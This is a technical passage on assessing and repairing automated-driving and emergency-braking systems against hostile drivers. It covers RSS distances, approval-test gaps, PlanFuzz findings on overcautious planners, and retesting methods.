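d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2bᵣ) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time of the rear car's driver or software. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating at rate a, and it then brakes at bᵣ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

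In the three-car example, the third car was 25 metres behind the victim. If its driver does not accelerate while reacting, the formula gives the same 47 metres as the earlier calculation. If the car could have been accelerating at 2 m/s² during the reaction time, the safe distance is longer:

d = 37.5 + 2.25 + 56 − 34.7 ≈ 61 metres

The result depends heavily on such assumptions, so an assessor should state them whenever an RSS distance decides whether a crash counts.

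### Blame and harm

Under RSS, the third driver is responsible for that crash because 25 metres was too close, even though that driver only responded to the others. The victim did nothing wrong by braking hard, since a front car may brake at up to b_f for any reason. The attacker braked at only 4 m/s² and is also blameless.

RSS is useful for deciding what a careful car must do, but its rules do not account for a driver's purpose, and the German insurance fraudster's conviction depended on purpose.

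An assessor needs a separate test for manipulation, which uses two runs. The first is the comparison run, in which the attacker drives normally. In the second, the attacker drives as it did in the original crash, but the victim brakes only as early and as hard as its own safety requires. If the crash disappears in both runs, the attacker caused it by exploiting the victim's automatic response, regardless of who is at fault under the traffic rules. The three-car crash meets this test because earlier, gentler braking would have prevented it.

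Hostile driving can still exploit a car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When an attacker cuts in and leaves less than the safe distance, the car behind is not at fault under RSS, but it must still brake. RSS sets only a minimum for this deceleration, so a car designed to always brake fully would comply with RSS while endangering the traffic behind it.

### Comparison with human drivers

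A reference driver shows what one idealised person could do. To find out whether the automatic system is worse than people in general, testers need to compare the two across many encounters with the same attacks and starting conditions. Capito and colleagues' simulations offer a possible way to do this, because they let both human drivers and driving software face their adaptive attacker.

The comparison should include crashes that the victim's response causes elsewhere, and it should account for their energy as well as their number. The three-car example ended in a crash whether AEB or a human driver braked the victim's car, but the crash with AEB had more than twice the energy.

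People also brake when it turns out they didn't need to. In 14 of the 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had done nothing. The researchers drew the events from a database that selected mostly for hard braking and swerving, so this proportion does not apply to normal driving. Still, it would be unfair to call every unnecessary AEB activation a defect when attentive drivers also brake unnecessarily.

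The table applies the four questions to three crashes described earlier.

| Crash | Realistic | Recurs | Avoidable | Worse than a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC cars 7 metres apart at 20 m/s | No, for ACC that meets ISO 15622 | Probably, since many similar manoeuvres worked | Yes, with a longer gap | Probably not, at a gap of 0.35 seconds |
| Autoware hits a parked police car | Yes, but AEB might have prevented it | Needs its own replay results | Yes; the car stopped when the attacker was absent | Very likely |
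| AEB stop followed by a rear-end crash | Yes, if the victim's driver is inattentive and the third car follows closely | Yes, but a slower brake response could make the victim hit the attacker | Yes, with earlier and gentler braking | Yes, in severity |

The police car crash is the clearest defect, because a person would not expect a parked car to move out of the way. The AEB crash is harder to classify, because the system protected the car's occupants from the attacker but made the crash behind them worse. A sensible report would call it a weakness in the braking strategy and give both results. The ACC crashes are mainly a warning against very short gaps.

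### What approval tests require

The US standard, FMVSS 127, has the most demanding AEB tests. According to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, it tests at higher speeds than UN Regulation 152 and the Euro NCAP consumer ratings, and it allows no contact. The table summarises the three. The entry for Regulation 152 describes the original 2020 version and notes later additions.

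| Scheme | Tests with other vehicles | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Stopped car at 10–80 km/h; car moving at 20 km/h, approached at 40–80 km/h; braking car at 50 or 80 km/h. With some braking by the driver, up to 100 km/h for the stopped and slower cars | Pedestrians at 10–65 km/h, partly in the dark; two tests for false activation | Final rule; deadline of September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to 2031 |
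| UN Regulation 152 | Stationary car, and car moving at 20 km/h, at up to 60 km/h; some contact allowed at the higher speeds | Pedestrians and, in later versions, cyclists; false activation | In force; the EU has required AEB for pedestrians and cyclists on all new cars since July 2026 |
| Euro NCAP | Stationary, slower and braking cars, at up to 80 km/h in the 2023 tests; also junctions and oncoming cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Voluntary star ratings; a new scheme began in 2026 |

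The American deadline is still uncertain. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. The November 2026 proposal would also give small manufacturers until 2032 and clarify how far test speeds may vary. The deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

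For more automated cars, amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the top speed under UN Regulation 157 from 60 to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended text from UNECE, the UN body responsible for these regulations, includes annexes on track tests and public-road tests, with guidance on how difficult a track test is.

### Does any test include a hostile driver?

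None of these schemes includes a vehicle that looks for the victim's weaknesses. The closest is the braking test in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127), in which both cars travel at the same speed, 12 to 40 metres apart, until the front car brakes to a standstill at 0.3 to 0.5 g. At 80 km/h, a gap of 12 metres is 0.54 seconds, so the test covers hard braking at a very short distance.

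The front car follows a fixed script. It stays in its lane, brakes once and does not respond to the car under test. Capito and colleagues criticise this kind of script because a clever system can learn to pass it without becoming safer in general. FMVSS 127 reduces the problem by letting the tester choose any gap and deceleration within the permitted ranges, though the basic manoeuvre is always the same. Euro NCAP's separate ratings for assisted driving include cut-ins, but those are also scripted.

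FMVSS 127 tests don't include a car behind the vehicle under test, which passes if it stops without touching the car in front. Suppose the vehicle does this by braking at 9 m/s² from 80 km/h. On the road, with another car following one second behind, the same braking could cause a crash. If the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the cars will collide at a relative speed of about 15 m/s (55 km/h), even though the vehicle would have passed the test.

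The tests for false activation involve only stationary objects. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other, and AEB must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Neither test includes a moving car that feints, or brakes and then pulls away.

The test conditions are also easier than those an attacker could choose. The road is straight and dry, with very good grip, and testing stops in rain or fog. No other vehicle may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path unless the test calls for one. A pass is therefore good evidence of how a system handles common crashes, but weak evidence of how it handles hostile driving.

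### Cybersecurity and safety standards

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A hostile driver leaves those components working as the manufacturer built them, so the regulation does not clearly apply.

ISO/SAE 21434, the related engineering standard, describes a process for identifying threats and judging their risk. It doesn't prescribe a list of attacks, so a manufacturer could include hostile manoeuvres in its analysis or leave them out. Berdich and Groza's analysis of AEB under this standard dealt with attacks on the car's internal network.

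ISO 21448 is a better fit because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation, as when software misreads another car's movement. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of the system by its user, but a sudden cut-in by another driver can still count as a condition that triggers a hazard, whether or not that driver means harm.

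Engineers usually judge the risk of a simulated crash partly by how often the conditions that cause it occur in ordinary traffic. A crash that requires a precise sequence of movements may be so rare that they reasonably accept the risk, but an attacker can produce that sequence on purpose, as often as they like. For hostile driving, the assessor should replace the traffic statistics with an estimate of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed, based on the replay results for that manoeuvre.

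## Changing the system and testing it again

Once an assessor has traced a crash to its cause and judged that cause a defect, the developer has to change the system. Most changes that make a system harder to provoke also make it perform worse in some way in ordinary driving. The table lists, for each cause, the repairs to try first and the side effects to look for.

| Diagnosed cause | Repairs to try first | Possible side effects |
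|---|---|---|
| Cars follow too closely | A gap that grows with speed | Lower road capacity, more cut-ins |
| Late, hard braking | Earlier, gentler braking that allows for traffic behind | More false activations |
| Followers speed up into an opened gap | A limit on closing speed | Slower traffic, more cut-ins |
| Blocked view | Memory, a sensor in another position, a longer gap | Braking for things that have gone |
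| Wrong prediction | Training on hostile trajectories | Worse predictions in ordinary traffic |
| Unsafe rule or setting | A corrected rule or setting | Unnecessary stops |

The pairing matters because a repair that addresses the wrong cause achieves little. Stronger brakes would not have helped the Autoware car that hit a parked police vehicle, because the software predicted that the vehicle would turn out of the way, so it never braked.

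### Longer gaps

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues expect their suggested minimum gap of 11 metres for adaptive cruise control (ACC) to help most at 20 m/s. At higher speeds, some attacks still worked at longer distances, so they also suggest a gap that changes with speed.

A fixed minimum gap of 11 metres would change little on a motorway. The shortest time gap in ISO 15622, 0.8 seconds, already equals more than 11 metres at any speed above 50 km/h. The minimum would matter in slower traffic, since 0.8 seconds at 30 km/h is less than 7 metres.

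A gap long enough to make the line of cars string stable would help more, but it would take up more road. The table shows the most cars one lane could carry per hour at 25 m/s if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the stated gap.

| Gap | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 0.28 s | 7,850 |
| 11 m | 0.44 s | 5,800 |
| 20 m | 0.8 s | 3,650 |
| 38 m | 1.53 s | 2,100 |
| 50 m | 2 s | 1,650 |

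Lengthening the gap between cars from 0.8 to 1.53 seconds, the shortest stable gap for the example controller, cuts the theoretical capacity by 42%. The real loss is probably smaller, because lines of cars with 0.8-second gaps are unstable. They slow down and bunch up, so they rarely carry the theoretical maximum.

Longer gaps also attract other drivers, so there will probably be more cut-ins, but each one will be less dangerous. A car that enters the middle of a 38-metre gap leaves about 17 metres on each side, compared with 8 metres in a 20-metre gap. Each cut-in delays the following car by the time it takes to travel one car length and one gap, which is 1.7 seconds at this speed. Twenty cut-ins would add only 34 seconds to a journey, but some drivers would find them annoying enough to choose the shortest setting.

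Developers can also improve stability without lengthening the gap. In the example controller, raising Kv, the response to speed differences, from 0.5 to 0.9 per second would make the controller string stable at a one-second gap if the sensors had no delay. The ride would be rougher because errors in the measured speed would affect the car's acceleration more.

### Braking earlier and more gently

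The next table uses the three-car example again, in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) started two seconds after the attacker vehicle began to brake and the third driver ran into the victim vehicle. This time the victim brakes at a steady rate just sufficient to avoid the attacker.

| Delay before the victim brakes | Braking needed to avoid the attacker | Gap the third driver needs |
|---|---|---|
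| 0.5 s | 3.7 m/s² | 9 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.3 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.2 m/s² | 22 m |
| 2.0 s | 6.7 m/s² | 35 m |

Gentler braking alone would not prevent the crash behind. With a two-second delay, it reduces the gap the third driver needs from 47 to 35 metres, which is still more than the 25 metres available. Also starting half a second sooner reduces it to 22 metres.

To start that early, the controller has to respond to the attacker's braking instead of waiting for a low time to collision (TTC). An attacker could then trigger it with a brief touch of the brakes, but the response would do less harm. If the victim brakes for one second and the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 3 metres for braking at 2 m/s² and by 13.5 metres for braking at 9 m/s². A sensible design would brake gently on weak evidence and fully only on strong evidence. Frequent gentle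 braking is still a problem, because a line of ACC cars can amplify even small changes in speed.

The brake lights could also come on at the warning stage, before the car slows. In the three-car example, the third driver would narrowly avoid the crash by starting to brake 0.9 seconds sooner. But if the lights often came on for no visible reason, drivers might learn to ignore them.

### Limiting how fast a car closes a gap

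Most successful attacks in *D4+* began with the attacker pulling away, which made the followers speed up. A limit on closing speed addresses this. A car 7 metres behind a leader travelling at a steady speed must brake at 7.1 m/s² to avoid a collision if it is closing at 10 m/s, but at only 0.6 m/s² if it is closing at 3 m/s.

A single limit that is safe at 7 metres would be needlessly slow at 50 metres, so the limit should depend on distance:

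v ≤ √(2b(d − d₀))

Here d₀ is the set distance and b is a comfortable deceleration. With b at 2 m/s² and d₀ at 7 metres, a car could close at 9.6 m/s from 30 metres away but at only 3.5 m/s from 10 metres away.

The limit removes the danger that followers create by accelerating, but not the danger from the attacker's braking. If the attacker brakes at 6 m/s² when the follower is 10 metres behind and closing at 3.5 m/s, the follower must brake at 6.6 m/s². The limit would also make lines of cars close up more slowly after a traffic light, leaving more room for cut-ins.

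### Allowing for traffic behind

A rear-facing sensor would let the controller choose a braking rate that protects the cars both ahead and behind. In the three-car example, the third driver can avoid the crash if the victim brakes at no more than about 5.5 m/s². If the victim starts braking after 1.5 seconds, it needs at least 5.2 m/s² to avoid the attacker, so rates between 5.2 and about 5.5 m/s² prevent both crashes. If it starts after two seconds, it needs at least 6.7 m/s², and no steady rate prevents both. Even then, braking at 6.7 instead of 9 m/s² reduces the speed of the rear impact from 15.5 to 9.4 m/s and its energy by 63%.

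These figures leave no margin in front, so a small error in estimating the attacker's braking would cause a crash with the attacker's car instead. The controller must also estimate the reaction time of the driver behind. If that driver takes 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the highest safe braking rate falls from 5.5 to 4.5 m/s².

Avoiding the car in front, with some margin, should take priority over allowing for traffic behind. Otherwise a second hostile driver could follow closely to make the victim's car brake too weakly. If the system keeps to that priority, allowing for traffic behind is probably the most direct way to fix an AEB stop that endangers a third party.

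### Restoring what the attacker hides

Keeping the road ahead in memory could prevent crashes like the one in which openpilot missed a bend because the attacker blocked its camera for about a second. At 15 m/s, a car travels 15 metres in a second, then needs about 17 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. The system should therefore store at least 32 metres of road.

Memory works well for lane edges and parked vehicles because they stay where they are. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s could be 1.5 metres away in any direction after one second. If the software keeps moving objects in memory for too long, the car will brake for people who have already left.

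Memory cannot help if the attacker has hidden the obstacle from the start. The car then needs a view from another position or enough room to stop. At 25 m/s, it needs about 42 metres to stop for a newly revealed car, which a two-second following gap would provide.

Extra sensors help only if they do not all fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect an obstacle 90% of the time and their failures are independent. If either one can trigger braking, the system detects 99% of obstacles but also brakes for either sensor's false detections. If braking requires a detection from both, false detections fall sharply, but the system detects only 81% of obstacles. A truck in front can block both sensors at once, so adding a sensor in a different position is usually more useful than adding another beside the first.

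### Training on hostile trajectories

Developers can train prediction models on the attacks that mislead them. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues shifted one car's recorded positions by up to a metre to cause the largest prediction errors. They then trained the model to predict the car's true path despite the shifts. They also trained it to recognise whether a car is going straight, moving left or moving right.

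The table gives the average errors before and after training on three collections of recorded traffic.

| Error measured | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, under attack | 5.17 → 3.51 m | 4.52 → 2.67 m | 3.93 → 2.90 m |
| Sideways, under attack | 1.66 → 0.61 m | 1.27 → 0.53 m | 1.54 → 0.41 m |
| Along the road, under attack | 3.78 → 1.76 m | 3.17 → 1.44 m | 3.42 → 1.26 m |
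| Overall, ordinary driving | 1.43 → 1.75 m | 0.79 → 1.20 m | 1.78 → 1.87 m |

Jiao and colleagues report that the method reduces errors under attack by 32% to 73%, although the overall error on ApolloScape fell by only 26%. The remaining sideways errors are large enough to matter, since they estimate that an error of 0.3 metres can put a car in the next lane on an American local road.

Predictions for ordinary scenes became worse in all three collections, with errors rising by 22%, 52% and 5%. Mixing ordinary and attacked scenes during training made this increase smaller. On Argoverse 2, it lowered the error in ordinary scenes from 1.20 metres to 1.07, but raised the error under attack from 2.67 metres to 3.33.

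Because the loss in ordinary driving affects every journey, whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the attacks someone could drive. Jiao and colleagues limited how far the positions could move, but Cao and colleagues found that a similar attack had almost no effect once they required realistic acceleration. Training on trajectories that a simulated car has driven would test the idea better, especially if the test counted crashes and unnecessary braking as well as prediction errors.

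Developers can also train a whole driving policy against an attacker. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes retraining the victim policy with the attacker still in the scene. *VCAT* (2024) warns that attackers in such training often keep exploiting weaknesses they have already found, so the victim improves little. Its method rewards the attacker for reaching unfamiliar situations. An assessor should compare the old and new policies both with and without an attacker, because the runs without one show whether retraining has made ordinary driving worse.

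### A separate check on commands

A supervisor is separate software that can block an unsafe command before it reaches the brakes or steering. Chen and Shin developed one called CADCA, which chooses between the driver's command and the automatic system's (*Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

CADCA first checks whether its data are consistent, for example whether another car's reported speed matches its change of position. If the data are inconsistent, it builds several possible versions of the scene, each treating different data as false. It then predicts whether each command could lead to a collision in any version. If both commands are safe, the driver's command takes effect. If only one is safe, CADCA uses it. If neither is safe, CADCA uses the command with the longer time to collision in the most likely version.

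Chen and Shin ran more than 15,700 simulated cases, but their main success rate of 98% applies only to rear-end situations. They counted a case as a success when CADCA blocked a command that would have caused a collision.

| What was false or faulty | Rear-end | Lane change | Side collision | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of data about another car | Over 98% | At least 93% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
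| Another car's whole status report | Over 92% | 42–64% | Over 92% | 42–64% |
| Another car's data and the victim's own sensing | 90–98% | 50–94% | 95–100% | 100% |

CADCA blocked no safe commands in the first group of tests. In the last group, it blocked up to 2.4% of safe commands in rear-end situations and 10.5% in side-collision situations. The lane-change success rates in that group all match a whole number of successes out of 18 cases, so a few cases could account for much of their variation.

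These results provide little evidence about hostile driving. Chen and Shin designed CADCA for faults, false data and bad commands, but a hostile driver's movements are real and the data about them are consistent. Chen and Shin acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the collision check by making other vehicles change course drastically while the data are false. They consider such control over other vehicles unrealistic, but a hostile driver already controls one of the vehicles nearby.

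The collision check would still run if the driver and the automatic system disagreed, but it might not help. CADCA classes a command as unsafe if it leads to a TTC of 4.5 seconds or less. Suppose an attacker is 36 metres ahead and 8 m/s slower, which gives a TTC of 4.5 seconds, and the victim's automatic system starts to brake. If the driver tried to override the braking by holding a steady speed, CADCA would block the driver's command, provided it classed the braking as safe. CADCA also cannot replace hard braking with gentler braking, because it only chooses between the two commands it receives.

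The tests also leave out emergency braking, the most dangerous part of the problem, because they limited acceleration and braking commands to 2 m/s², far below the rate of an emergency stop. The victim car had only a front camera and radar, so it depended on radio messages for information about cars behind it. A supervisor for hostile driving would need its own rear sensor and the ability to choose an intermediate braking rate.

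### What a formal guarantee assumes

A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour within stated limits, including dangerous manoeuvres that simulation can miss. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) studies three cars travelling one metre apart at 60 km/h. Each car had a basic distance controller and received extra acceleration commands over a network, and an attacker could falsify those commands.

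They calculated a region that contains every combination of gaps and speeds the false commands could produce. If the region included a crash, they tightened the limits on those commands until it no longer did. The limits fell from about 1 m/s² to about 0.2 m/s². In their simulation, an attack that caused a crash under the original limits no longer caused one, but the cars took longer to reach the desired speed.

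The proof assumes that every car obeys its limit and that the leader also adjusts its speed to the car behind, but a hostile leader would do neither.

Guarantees for following distance have a similar weakness. A car travelling at 25 m/s that starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 m/s² is provably safe with a gap of just over 5 metres, if no car ahead ever brakes harder than 6 m/s². It needs 22 metres if an attacker ahead brakes at 9 m/s². An attacker can also cut in at a distance that is already too short, or hit something and stop almost instantly.

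If the guarantee assumes harder braking, it is stronger but requires a longer gap, which has the same effects on capacity and cut-ins. The guarantee also covers only the cars named in it, so, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), it may not protect the following car.

Guarantees are still useful because they replace a vague claim of safety with assumptions that an assessor can test. The car can also monitor those assumptions as it drives. If another vehicle brakes harder than the assumed limit, the car can restore its following distance and record the event.

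### When caution becomes the fault

Many of these repairs make a system more cautious, which creates a different weakness. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects and vehicles that make driving software stop or give up a manoeuvre when its path is clear.

To define unnecessary caution for their tool, PlanFuzz, the researchers wrote rules about what should not change a driving decision. One rule is that objects outside the lane lines should not stop a car from following an empty lane. PlanFuzz places objects where, under these rules, they should not affect the decision, then moves them using a genetic search. It uses the planner's code to measure how close each decision is to changing. For example, if the planner requires 2.11 metres of free width, an arrangement that leaves 2.3 metres scores better than one that leaves 2.6.

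Wan and colleagues started from 40 simulated drives covering eight driving situations. They report 11,912 individual starting points in one place and 28,789 in another. Their search found nine vulnerabilities in two versions of Apollo's planner and one of Autoware's. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

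In a repeat search from starting points known to lead to these faults, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one, compared with 208 seconds without its guidance. A general-purpose fuzzing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

The triggers included cardboard boxes beside a lane, bicycles parked near a stop sign, and moving vehicles. A car following closely in the same lane kept Apollo from changing lanes, and vehicles in neighbouring lanes made Autoware brake. In simulation, an Autoware car was still waiting at the boxes after about 30 minutes. The researchers also manually drove a real car past similar objects and fed the sensor data to Autoware's planner, which produced a stop decision in every frame.

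Eight of the nine vulnerabilities came from overly cautious rules or settings, and the other was probably a programming error. Apollo, for instance, keeps a 0.4-metre margin from static obstacles. If obstacles sit just outside both lines of a 2.7-metre lane, the margins leave 1.9 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked for a car 2.11 metres wide.

Wan and colleagues suggest shrinking the margins at low speed. A margin of 0.2 metres at crawling speed would leave 2.3 metres, enough for the car to creep through. But the car would also have less room if someone stepped out from behind the boxes, and Wan and colleagues warn that reducing existing margins could make it less safe.

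The faults Wan and colleagues found in Apollo 5.0 were also present in version 6.0, and in 2026 Kim and colleagues found new causes of unnecessary standstills in version 7.0. Any repair that widens a margin or lengthens the system's memory should be tested with a search like PlanFuzz, because a car that stops on a clear road can cause a crash behind it.

### Retesting the changed system

The assessor should first replay the old crashes, both exactly and with small variations. To rule out with 95% confidence that a manoeuvre still causes a crash at least 5% of the time, the assessor needs 59 independent replays without a crash. Turning the repair off should bring the crash back, and if it doesn't, something else has changed.

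A fixed trajectory may fail only because the repaired car drives slightly differently and is no longer where the attacker expects it. The assessor should therefore start a new search from each old manoeuvre that can adjust the manoeuvre's timing, speed and position.

A repair can move a weakness or create a new one, so the next step is a new search that is independent of the old crashes. It should have at least as many runs and hours as the search that found the original defect, and it should cover varied attacks. Celik and colleagues chose a method called a generative flow network because it is designed to produce diverse manoeuvres instead of only the highest-scoring ones.

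Running the same search on the old version tests whether the search can find the known defect. If it cannot, its failure to find a defect in the new version is weak evidence that none exists.

The assessor should next run the ordinary-driving tests on both the old and new software. Recorded journeys are an easy way to start, because both versions can process the same sensor data and an engineer can examine each moment when only one of them would brake. The recorded traffic cannot react to a different decision, so the comparison is reliable only up to that moment, and simulation or track tests have to cover what happens afterwards.

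The official false-activation tests use a steel plate and parked cars, so they are too narrow to check a repair that changes how the car responds to moving traffic. The assessor should add tests with a car that slows to turn off the road, one that drifts within its lane and one that brakes briefly before pulling away. Each test should include following traffic, and the results should give the number of activations, the speed lost and the smallest gap to the vehicle behind.

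If the repair passes, the report should state the conditions and the search effort behind the result. A clean result might read like this:

No attack succeeded against software version 4.2 in 2,000 guided runs from 20 starting points or in 300 random runs. The searches took 90 hours. The attacker could brake at up to 8 m/s² and had to stay at least 2 metres from the victim. The same guided search found the original defect in version 4.1 after 140 runs. On 5,000 km of recorded driving, version 4.2 would have braked 12 times when version 4.1 would not, and 9 of those activations would have been unnecessary.

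The figures are invented, but they illustrate the information a reader needs to judge the result. From the 300 random runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such random manoeuvres would succeed. The developer can weigh the nine unnecessary activations against the benefit of the repair, and has a reason to examine those nine moments before releasing the new version.
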